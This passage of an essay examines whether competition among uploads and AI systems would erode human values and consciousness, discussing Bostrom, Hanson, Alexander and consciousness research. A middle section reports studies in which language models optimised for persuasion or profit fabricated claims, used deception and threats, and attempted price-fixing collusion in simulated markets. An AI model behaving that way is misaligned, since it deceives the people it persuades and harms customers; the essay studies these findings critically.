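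Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, has similar doubts about Malthus. His *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025) accepts the logic of the Malthusian trap but says that its premises have seldom held. Population catches up with resources only if conditions stay the same for long enough. Farming populations usually grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better technique tended to come before they reached the limit. World population seems to have risen more or less continuously since farming began, rather than settling at a ceiling. Demographers now expect it to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and the world can already grow enough food for that many people.

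Devereaux adds that two societies can be equally short of food and still differ greatly in comfort. One peasant eats 3,000 calories a day and lives in a wooden house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. Another eats the same amount but lives in a mud hut with no pottery and gets water from a well. Extra comforts do not necessarily lead to more births, so population growth need not cancel them out.

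This corrects Alexander's story about the rats, who give up everything except the search for food. It is less reassuring about uploads, which could multiply too fast for new inventions to keep up. Their comforts might also be less secure than a Roman peasant's roof tiles, which were useless for making more peasants. A simulated aqueduct would run on the same computers as everything else, and another upload could use that computing power to copy itself. The same may be true of almost everything uploads own.

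Another objection is that selection works at several levels at once. Selfish individuals may do well within a tribe, but a tribe full of them loses to one whose members help each other. Similarly, cancer cells outgrow neighboring cells, but animals with poor defenses against cancer leave fewer young, so most animals have good defenses. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar check on culture, in which customs that badly damage a community tend to disappear when that community loses to others.

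Selection between groups might become stronger among copyable minds, since thousands of copies of one trustworthy mind would make an excellent team. But it protects only what helps a group win. It would favor loyalty and honesty among teammates, but would favor art only if art made the artists fight or work better. Kulveit and colleagues also point out a weakness in the check on culture. A doctrine that ruined its human followers used to die with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

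### Language models that compete for approval

Nobody can yet run the experiment with uploads, but researchers have begun using language models to test the brake on markets and elections. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) asked what happens when developers train a model purely to win people over.

El and Zou used two fairly small models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played twenty people, who each explained what they thought of the versions and picked a favorite. One method trained the model to write more like the winning versions. A second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's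 comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and a separate model looked for false or harmful content. The table gives results for text feedback. A gain of five points means the trained model won 55% of the comparisons.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False content before training | False content after |
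|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behavior also increased. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

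El and Zou's headline percentages make some of these changes look larger than they are. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that gained Llama 6.3 points, deception rose by only 5.7%. The 14% amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The checking model reviewed the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained versions scored exactly the same. The rise in false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much better supported, but it occurred only with Qwen. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

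The audience was simulated, which is another reason for caution. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and education instead of personal biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but false election claims did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) is about a gap between what AI judges prefer and what engages real users.

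El and Zou did test one result on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions written by Llama and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which was close to the simulated result. The model had become more persuasive, but the participants never received the product, so they could not discover that a case was not silicone, return it and warn others. A simulated audience can show only what wins approval at first sight, and Armstrong's point about information depends on how much of that approval would survive experience.

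The study also stops before a multipolar trap can form. The trained model beats an untrained rival, as Steve did when he switched off his filter. If the rival trained the same way, the two would presumably split the audience evenly again, while making more false claims than before.

Later work found a stronger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to act as prosecutors in real criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, and was scored only on how far the juror moved toward a conviction. With a skeptical juror, the average shift produced by the smaller model rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

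Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's opinion. The training did not distinguish between honest and dishonest success. Not all of the fabrication was deliberate, since the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications as training went on.

Wei and colleagues then penalized the models for coercion and deceit. This cut the number of dishonest or coercive tactics by more than half, but the smaller model became only 27% more persuasive, compared with about 75% in the original training. Alexander's argument depends on trade-offs like this, where a company that trains with the penalty gets a more honest model but loses customers, voters or verdicts to a company that does not.

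In other experiments, nobody trained the models to persuade. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes something close to pure selection. In one version, a population of agents came to use less computation and make more mistakes, although nobody had told them how payment worked or given them any feedback. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid for contracts and revised their own strategies drifted toward deception, and honest strategies lost out. *Evolving Deception* acknowledges that its simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation, which is one of the main things that keep real contractors honest.

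A longer simulation had more mixed results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen leading models that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to make a profit, with no guidance on how to behave. Of the 2,583 emails they sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. A model was more likely to send such an email if it had recently received one or was short of stock.

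Bad behavior became less common as the year went on, and the more capable models were no worse than the others. Neither finding fits a simple race to the bottom. About a fifth of the bad emails were attempts at collusion, in which the sellers tried to escape competition at their customers' expense. Li and colleagues found no sign of intent in the models' recorded reasoning for most false claims. Many of these claims were about payments that the sender could have checked.

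Researchers are also trying to repair the brake. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models sell the same product, and customers buy from the cheapest one they can see. The models failed to prevent ruinous price wars, but specially trained models kept the market more stable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) designs reputation penalties that a marketplace operator could impose on dishonest sellers without retraining the models. But operators compete for sellers, so an operator can impose these penalties only if sellers cannot easily move to a marketplace without them.

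## Bostrom's two scenarios of evolution going wrong

Before he describes how the future could go wrong, Bostrom tries to undermine the Panglossian view that competition among copyable minds might lead somewhere good even if every restraint on it failed. The argument for this view is that evolution has already turned bacteria into people who write symphonies, without anyone coordinating it.

### Why past success proves little

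Evidence normally supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely. But as Bostrom pointed out in his argument about luck, observers always find that life on their own planet succeeded, whether such success is common or rare. They can't use the record to tell which it is, just as someone who surveys only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning.

The 2004 paper concludes that the record gives optimists no support. *Superintelligence* repeats the argument ten years later, but says only that the record may give them little support. The softer wording is wise, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and some think that existence favors hypotheses on which observers are common.

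Luck of this kind can't explain the longer lives and higher productivity of the last few centuries. To question whether those gains will continue, Bostrom has to rely on his other objection, that a trend can end. His later book has a good example. Carriages and plows made horses more useful, but then cars and tractors replaced horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s.

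Confidence in progress is fairly new. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that hardly anyone before the eighteenth century expected material life to change. *Superintelligence* adds that the past was not so benign, since evolution produced enormous suffering along with minds and language.

Bostrom's two scenarios leave out sudden catastrophes such as nuclear war. In both, life keeps getting more complex and capable, so nothing goes wrong by the usual signs of progress.

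### Minds that outsource themselves

The first scenario starts with uploads that make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience advances until engineers can separate a mind into modules, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect one upload's module to another's. At first the modules need training before they can work together. Modules that follow a common standard need less training, so they earn more, and the standard spreads.

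An upload then notices that a company can do its accounts more cheaply than it can. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and run its life. Each purchase makes sense on its own. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They are slightly less efficient at every task, so over time the others replace them.

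The resulting network of specialists might not feel anything, in which case the society would be Bostrom's Disneyland with no children. He does not object to minds that run on silicon. He compares such a network to corporations and states, which are complex and powerful but which most people value only for what they do for somebody.

The scenario depends on minds being easy to split into separate modules. Bostrom acknowledges that a mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it, in which case there would be little outsourcing. He refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that companies employ people instead of buying every task on the market because dealing with suppliers has its own costs. Suppose an upload spends 10 units of computing power a day on arithmetic, and a specialist charges 4 units for the same work. If explaining the problems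 and checking the answers takes another 3 units, outsourcing saves the upload 3 units a day, but if it takes 8, the upload is better off doing the arithmetic itself.

Nobody knows which case would be more typical, because human brains can't exchange parts. Bostrom says only that he sees no compelling reason to be confident that roughly human-like minds would remain the most efficient.

### All work and no fun

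In the second scenario, minds stay whole and conscious, but they no longer love, joke, play or make art. The fittest worker might be one that does only drab, repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

Present life looks nothing like this, but Bostrom thinks it is a poor guide to the future because people's preferences don't match their environment. Selection is already reducing that mismatch. He notes that Hutterite women, whose religious community rejects birth control, have nine children on average. He also cites research in which women with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Such differences take generations to matter among humans but would matter far sooner among uploads.

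The mismatch explains why people are rich now, but it doesn't explain why they dance, since our Pleistocene ancestors danced and joked without being rich. If fun survived the Ice Age, it might also survive in an economy of uploads.

Bostrom's answer starts from the idea that much of our fun may have evolved as a signal of qualities that others can't see directly. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, so peahens that prefer large tails get fit mates. A witty or musical person may be demonstrating a good brain in much the same way. Minds that still needed to demonstrate such qualities might therefore continue activities like singing.

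Bostrom doubts that costly displays would survive among uploads, though he can't rule it out. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. They could also prove their abilities with fewer resources, much as loan applicants now show bank statements rather than a Rolex. A signal must be hard to fake, but it can be easy for anyone telling the truth to send, and an audit meets both conditions. An upload that proved its abilities through an audit would have an advantage over one that spent years learning the violin to prove them.

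Even if costly displays survived, they might have no value in themselves. At potlatches, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth. Bostrom writes that future displays might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Play seems vulnerable for another reason, which he gives in *Superintelligence*. Young animals play to learn skills, and a mind copied from a skilled adult already has them.

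This argument is persuasive about display, but many of the activities on Bostrom's list also serve other purposes. Conversation spreads information, for example, and friendship makes people easier to trust. Competing minds would still need both, though perhaps in a form that nobody today would recognize or enjoy.

### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which spend everything on surviving, growing and copying themselves. Fitness-maximizers could outcompete eudaemonic agents in two senses. They could take everything, so that the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps in the same numbers as before, but make up a shrinking share of the population and hold a shrinking share of the wealth.

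Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster as well, though it sounds much milder. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter others could have used for something meaningful. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents could defend their property forever. Even if they could, the law would protect only what they already owned, and their more efficient rivals would reach most unclaimed territory first.

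The figures below are invented, but they show what the second kind of loss involves.

| Outcome | All resources | Held by eudaemonic agents | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| They die out | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| They keep only what they had | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| They also gain from trade | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| They never have rivals | 600 | 600 | 100% |

Eudaemonic agents who keep only what they had are no worse off than at the start, but they have 590 units less than they would have had without rivals. Whether that is a disaster depends on one's ethics. It is an enormous loss to anyone who judges a future by the total good in it, but someone who thinks a harm needs a victim may ask who was harmed, since most of the people who would have used those units never exist.

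The eudaemonic agents' share of resources is a poor measure of how they fare, because gains from trade can increase their resources tenfold even as their share falls to 10%. Bostrom accepts this later in the paper, where he says that robots without feelings could own property and still benefit everyone else if they increased total resources enough. So a shrinking share is a disaster only when the rivals use up more resources than they add.

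### How much Bostrom claims

The paper's case for controlling evolution applies only if evolution leads to these scenarios by default. Bostrom writes that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption." He gives no probability, and his statement does not imply even odds. This uncertainty is a reason to question confidence that all will be well, but it does not show that a drastic remedy would be worth its risks, because that depends on how likely the scenarios are.

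*Superintelligence* is equally cautious, but it makes the second scenario more specific and possibly much worse. In its eleventh chapter, drudgery comes first, in an economy of uploads, and outsourcing follows as the uploads edit themselves or give way to other kinds of AI. Investors copy the most profitable workers, who are likely to be those who gladly work for subsistence. Their legal status would hardly matter, since a free worker on a subsistence wage has no more left to spend than a slave. Many might live for a single day, because deleting a tired upload and starting a rested copy is cheaper than letting it sleep.

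Such a worker need not be miserable. A section of the chapter, reprinted in 2017 as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging this just by imagining oneself in the job. It also sets aside surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Owners could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, so its happiness would depend on which mood was most productive.

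Bostrom doesn't know which mood would make workers most productive. Cheerfulness may have evolved to show others that a person was healthy and well liked, in which case people may be happier than efficient work requires. A sullen or anxious worker might make fewer mistakes. He describes someone on a steep treadmill whose next break, 49 years away, will be their death. But the best workers might instead be joyfully eager, and their simulated mountaintop palaces would cost very little. The 2004 paper holds that drudgery makes the world less valuable, whereas here Bostrom thinks it might make the world worse than an empty one. He wants somebody to keep the power to intervene, or at least to let such workers end their lives.

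The book also says that the traits people value would be the ones that win only if there were something like a pre-established harmony. There has been some harmony so far because evolution shaped what people value. People enjoy friendship, for example, partly because it helped their ancestors survive. The same process might fit future minds to their own circumstances, so that they came to like lives that would horrify us.

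### Hanson's defense of the ems

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy much like this one and finds much to like in it. He assumes that researchers learn to emulate human brains within about a century, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He also assumes that regulation is light and that people still understand brains too poorly to redesign an emulated mind, or "em", beyond a limited set of tweaks.

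Employers copy whoever is best at each job. Hanson estimates that once they can choose among a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every few weeks, but the number of ems grows with it. Most are copies of about a thousand exceptionally able people, and they work perhaps twelve hours a day.

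The ems' poverty is mainly a lack of free time. Hanson's *Introduction* describes ems who live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, cold, illness or intense pain. They have friends, lovers and colleagues, and they love their jobs. Hanson writes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." At any one time most ems are "spurs," copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson expects a spur to regard its end as something like forgetting an afternoon.

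He sees nothing unusual in near-subsistence wages, since nearly all animals, and most people before the industrial era, have lived near subsistence. His blog post *Lift Up Your Eyes* argues that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. *Superintelligence 18* quotes his advice to readers who want to reject such descendants. He says that foragers often despised farmers' ways, and that parents tempted to disown a child should first look closely at how the child lives.

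In 2016 Hanson was asked in a post on the economics site Econlib to rate some futures from 0 to 10. He gave a 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it died out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the em stage, partly because ems would have a decent chance of going further. If biological humans died out a year after that, he would take off only a tenth of a point. He added that in his book he claims expertise on facts, not values.

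The ems' approval of their lives is weaker evidence than it looks, because employers would have selected ems who approve. Their memories could also mislead them. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), Alexander describes an arrangement in which one em goes on vacation every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, but for each day the original spends on vacation, the copies spend a thousand days working.

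### Alexander's reply

Alexander admired the book and grants that on utilitarian grounds it is hard to object to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment. He knows his own values are provincial and arbitrary but wants to defend them anyway.

Alexander also doubts that ems would stay as human as Hanson expects. Hanson allows for tweaks, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks a few would be enough to make ems much less human. Some antidepressants already suppress sexual desire. Stimulants already focus attention, and their side effects would matter much less to a mind with a backup copy and no body. In his worst case, an employer controls a worker's reward center, the part of the brain that makes things feel good, and the worker might never have, or want to have, a thought about anything except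 the task.

At that point Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between ems and what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Robots replace its workers, algorithms replace its inventor and chief executive, and banks run by software replace its shareholders. Finally the company stops selling to parents who drive their children to soccer practice and makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other such companies, so the economy keeps growing but no longer serves anyone.

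Alexander doesn't think this would be the worst future. If the machines felt nothing, he could regard them as morally neutral, while people lived off their investments in quiet enclaves. He calls that outcome much better than we have any right to expect.

Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimates what human habits accomplish. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to adapt them than to discard them. Hanson adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is the sort of person who would be worth copying in an em economy.

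Hanson is probably right that a mind stripped of everything but concentration would do many jobs badly. But his example of breaks is weak, because copying could replace them. Alexander's review describes a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital copies the rested surgeon, deletes the copy when it tires and starts another, so no copy ever needs to sleep. A reader of Hanson's reply also pointed out that the rewards for tinkering would be large, because an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry.

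The disagreement is partly about timing. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances, and he expects the age of ems to last only a calendar year or two, although ems run so fast that they would experience millennia. After that, his *Introduction* predicts behavior ever better adapted to competition and living standards near subsistence, unless a universe-wide government regulates strongly. This prediction is close to Bostrom's starting point.

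Hanson's more hopeful picture also depends on ems arriving before human-level AI. Alexander thought in 2016 that AI would come first, and AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation. AI workers not copied from humans would have no human habits for competition to preserve, except those they picked up in training.

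## Whether competition would eliminate consciousness

A worker with no human habits could still have conscious experiences. But in Bostrom's first scenario, minds outsource one ability after another, which could eliminate conscious experience too. Whether competition would do this depends partly on economics and partly on what consciousness is, which researchers still disagree about.

"Consciousness" here means experience, such as what it is like to smell coffee or have a headache. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and a thermostat presumably lacks it.

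### The argument in four premises

Bostrom tells a story without numbering any steps, but the story needs four premises.

1. Selection acts only on what a system does.
2. Systems without experience can do the same work as conscious ones, or better work.
3. Those systems are cheaper.
4. Nothing stops them from taking over.

If all four are true, conscious minds lose their place in the economy and eventually disappear. Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society". It could contain structures far smarter and more intricate than anything alive today, but nobody whose welfare mattered.

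Bostrom has no objection to minds that run on silicon, so a world of conscious machines would still have inhabitants. He cares whether anyone feels anything. He points out that people delete complex computer code without guilt, and that they don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased part of a brain if the rest then works better. Neither the code nor the piece of brain can feel anything on its own.

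Premise 1 is almost obviously true. An employer who buys accounts pays for correct figures, whether or not the bookkeeper found the job boring. But experience could still matter to selection through its effects. Selecting for good accounts would also select against feeling if boredom makes bookkeepers careless, and for feeling if the only way to build a good bookkeeper is to build one that feels.

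Joe Carlsmith gives a cautious version of the worry in ForeCast's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*. He expects a process that selects hard for power to select neither for nor against consciousness, joy and beauty, and to lose them by default. But such a process would keep consciousness if power required it, so the argument depends heavily on premise 2.

### Three purchases

Take an upload copied from an accountant called Ruth, and suppose that the copy is conscious to begin with.

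Ruth first pays a service to do her arithmetic. This hardly threatens her experience as a whole, since people who use calculators stay conscious. But she no longer has the small experience of carrying the one, and she can tell that it is gone.

Next she buys a language service, which turns her thoughts into sentences and other people's sentences into signals the rest of her mind can use. She can still see colors and worry about her clients, but if she used to think partly in words, some of her thinking has moved to the supplier. The supplier also writes everything she says about her inner life. If clients prefer an accountant who sounds warm and content, the supplier has a reason to make her sound that way whatever she feels.

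Finally, Ruth buys planning from an executive service, which reads her goals, chooses what to do and directs the other services. Her perceptions, memories and moods may keep running for a while, but they no longer affect the work. They still use computing power, so the service could save money by switching them off. This is the most plausible point in the story for her experience to end, if it ends at all.

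Hardly anyone would notice, because her clients would still get correct accounts and her friends would hear the same voice. Ruth noticed losing arithmetic because she still had the memory and attention to compare before and after, but the last purchase takes those away. Similarly, patients with Anton's syndrome lose both visual experience and the ability to tell that it has gone. After brain damage blinds them, they make up descriptions of their surroundings and insist that they can see.

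### Exact copies and redesigned minds

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for a version of this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behavior never changes.

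If the final, all-silicon system felt nothing, experience must have disappeared as chips replaced neurons, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.

If consciousness faded as silicon chips replaced a person's neurons, someone halfway through the process would have only faint experiences. Chalmers calls this person Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is sane and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon system would be conscious, though he offers the argument as a reason for belief, not a proof.

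There are doubts about the first step. Carlsmith points out that replacing a brain's parts one by one may be physically impossible. For example, cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, which nobody could replace without changing the rest of the cell. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar materials to support the right organization.

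Carlsmith therefore prefers a simpler case, in which someone discovers that their brain is a computer made of gold. A silver computer running the same program would also conclude that it was conscious, and no step in the program depends on which metal the computer is made of. Carlsmith finds it hard to believe that only the gold computer would be right.

If Chalmers is right, Ruth is conscious as an upload, provided the copy is detailed enough. His principle covers only functional isomorphs, systems whose parts affect one another in exactly the same pattern. He thinks matching the pattern at the level of neurons would probably be enough.

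Ruth's first purchase breaks the pattern, so the principle no longer covers her. The story about Joe doesn't apply to her either, because it depends on his being wrong about his experience, whereas Ruth can accurately say that she no longer feels herself doing sums. The argument therefore doesn't rule out experience shrinking as abilities are lost. Finding out whether it would shrink requires a theory of which kind of organization matters.

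### Whether experience helps a mind work

The philosopher Susan Schneider defended something close to premises 2 and 3 in a 2016 essay for Nautilus. People attend consciously to what is new or difficult. A learner driver thinks about every turn, while an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly thinks about driving. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so Schneider asks whether anything would still require slow, deliberate attention. If not, consciousness would be an inefficiency that a self-improving system might remove. Schneider doesn't claim to know how this will turn out, and describes a "wait-and-see approach" to machine consciousness in Edge's *The Future of the Mind*.

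The best reply to Schneider is Eric Schwitzgebel's *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016), a blog post by another philosopher. Schwitzgebel argues that a superintelligence would not run out of hard problems, because other superintelligences would keep creating them. A mind that could outthink its rivals would have an advantage, and there is no obvious limit to how clever the rivals could get. So the competition that is supposed to make consciousness obsolete might keep it useful. (A reader objected that the first superintelligence would suppress all the others. In that case, the novelty would end, but so would the competition.)

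Schwitzgebel adds that a large system has to share information among its parts to coordinate what they do. Many scientists connect consciousness with this kind of sharing. According to workspace theories, the brain consists largely of specialized processes that unconsciously recognize faces, parse grammar or keep the body upright. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a small shared channel that the other processes can read.

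The neuroscientists who developed the leading version think that being conscious of something is nothing more than this. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the workspace evolved to let the specialists share information flexibly. If they are right, premise 2 is false for any work that needs such sharing.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested how useful a workspace is to a machine. They searched the company's model Claude for internal patterns that make it likely to say a particular word later, and they call the collection of these patterns the J-space. At any moment, the J-space contains only a few dozen concepts, which make up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

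The researchers gave Claude a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in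 fluent Spanish.

These results support part of Schneider's picture, since much skilled work runs automatically. But the model also needed processing that was not automatic. Nobody designed the J-space; it emerged from training that adjusted the model according to its output, much as selection acts only on what a system does. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

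None of this shows that Claude feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues study access consciousness, which means only that information is available for reasoning and speech, and they take no position on experience. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that, unlike humans, Claude has no body, its long-term connections don't change as a result of a conversation, and it largely lacks the self-sustaining loops of activity found in brains.

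If workspace theories are right, Ruth can outsource her arithmetic and much of her grammar without losing consciousness, because such routine processing already happens outside the workspace. But planning is much of what a workspace is for, so her experience would end when she outsourced that too. The service that plans for her also has to reason flexibly, so it presumably needs its own workspace and might be conscious instead. If a single process planned for a thousand clients, a thousand conscious minds could become one. This would be a terrible loss, but the society would still contain some consciousness.

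Schneider's critics can also appeal to evolution, since brains use a lot of energy and consciousness presumably evolved because it helped. In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) agree that consciousness helped, but only because of how brains developed. Early animals reacted to threats by reflex. Mammals later began to imagine possible futures, using much of the same circuitry that handled real sights and pains. An animal that imagined a predator would therefore have started to flee from it, unless its brain kept track of what was happening here and now. Sritriratanarak and Garcia call this ability experiential awareness, and argue that engineers could build machines of any intelligence without it by leaving out the old reflexes.

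The argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong. A robot that plans ahead also has to distinguish its camera images from its simulations, or it will brake for pedestrians that exist only in the simulation. Engineers could solve this by storing the two separately, but it isn't clear that this would remove the awareness as Sritriratanarak and Garcia define it, and they leave open whether their definition involves feeling. An upload copied from a human brain would also have the old reflexes, so it would need the awareness until somebody removed those reflexes.

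### Biological views and illusionism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone could produce consciousness, and looks for its basis in living bodies, which must regulate themselves to survive. If he is right, Ruth may have permanently stopped feeling anything when the scan destroyed her brain and she became software. Her three purchases would then make no difference to her experience.

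Competition could still eliminate consciousness indirectly, by pushing people to upload or by replacing them with machines. If digital minds feel nothing, premise 2 is easier to defend, because any AI that does a person's job equally well does it without experience. A ban on outsourcing among uploads would protect nobody, and the only way to preserve experience would be to preserve living beings.

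Seth also co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness. It notes that many proposed signs of consciousness, such as monitoring one's own thinking, are also useful for general intelligence. One explanation is that making a system intelligent tends to make it conscious too. The report also gives Seth's alternative, that machines may come to solve similar problems in similar ways to conscious animals without being conscious themselves. Scientists found these signs by studying humans and other animals that are both intelligent and conscious, so they can't easily tell whether the signs indicate intelligence or consciousness.

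The report includes a statistical model that combines theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. The user decides which signs of consciousness the system shows and how much weight to give theories based on behavior, computation, physical structure, living organisms, or organisms in their surroundings. The resulting probability that current language models are conscious varies greatly with these choices.

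| Reading of the evidence | Theories given most weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Behavior and computation | 0.793 |
| Generous | All equally | 0.397 |
| Generous | Organisms and their surroundings | 0.099 |
| Skeptical | All equally | 0.005 |

Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures show how much depends on the assumptions, not what the true range is. A fly could never do Ruth's accounts, but it gets 0.913 on settings they admit are speculative.

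A regulator who wanted to stop Ruth before the fatal purchase would therefore have no reliable test. Asking her would help little, even if she still spoke for herself. When Anthropic's researchers removed Claude's J-space patterns and asked it what being Claude was like, its answers became flatter and more mechanical. But its descriptions of another person's experience changed in the same way, so the removal may only have made it worse at writing about experience.

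Illusionists think it is a mistake to look for a moment when consciousness disappears. They accept that people see colors and suffer headaches, but think the brain misrepresents itself as having the private inner quality that seems to accompany these states. Dehaene and Naccache are sympathetic to this view, and suggest that human consciousness may be a "user illusion", an imperfect model that people have of themselves.

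Premise 2 is then trivially true in one sense, because humans already do all their work without the inner glow. Ruth could still lose her model of herself, along with states that do what pain and pleasure do in people. Competition might preserve some of these, since a mind that keeps track of its own attention can control it better. Whether losing the rest would matter depends on which of a mind's activities deserve moral concern, and a brain scan could not settle that question.

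### Whether welfare needs experience

Bostrom's term "uninhabited" also assumes that nothing can go well or badly for a being without experience. Carlsmith's example of kicking makes this plausible. Kicking a parked car is wrong because the car belongs to somebody, but kicking a stray dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, and the obvious explanation is that the dog feels the kick.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing AI agents may have wellbeing even if they are not conscious. This is probably wrong if wellbeing is simply pleasure. But on another leading theory, wellbeing is getting what one wants, and an agent that keeps a list of goals, forms plans and acts on them might have wants. *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly proposes a "Coalition of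 Agents" that includes those without feelings. A commenter replied that an algorithm only appears to have goals, and only to a conscious observer who interprets it that way.

After Ruth's last purchase, a network of services still pursues her goals, with more success than before. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, this may be good for somebody. But many of Ruth's goals were about experience, such as hearing music and enjoying her friends' company. The network does not fulfil those goals by buying a concert ticket that nobody will use.

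Companies are another difficulty for the view that something can have welfare without experience. They also have goals and plans, yet almost nobody thinks that closing a company is wrong in itself. A defender of the view could reply that a company has no wants of its own, but would then need to explain why an AI agent does. So Bostrom's society may have more inhabitants than he allows, but they would lack most of what he wanted to save.

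### Cost, obstacles and the weakest premise

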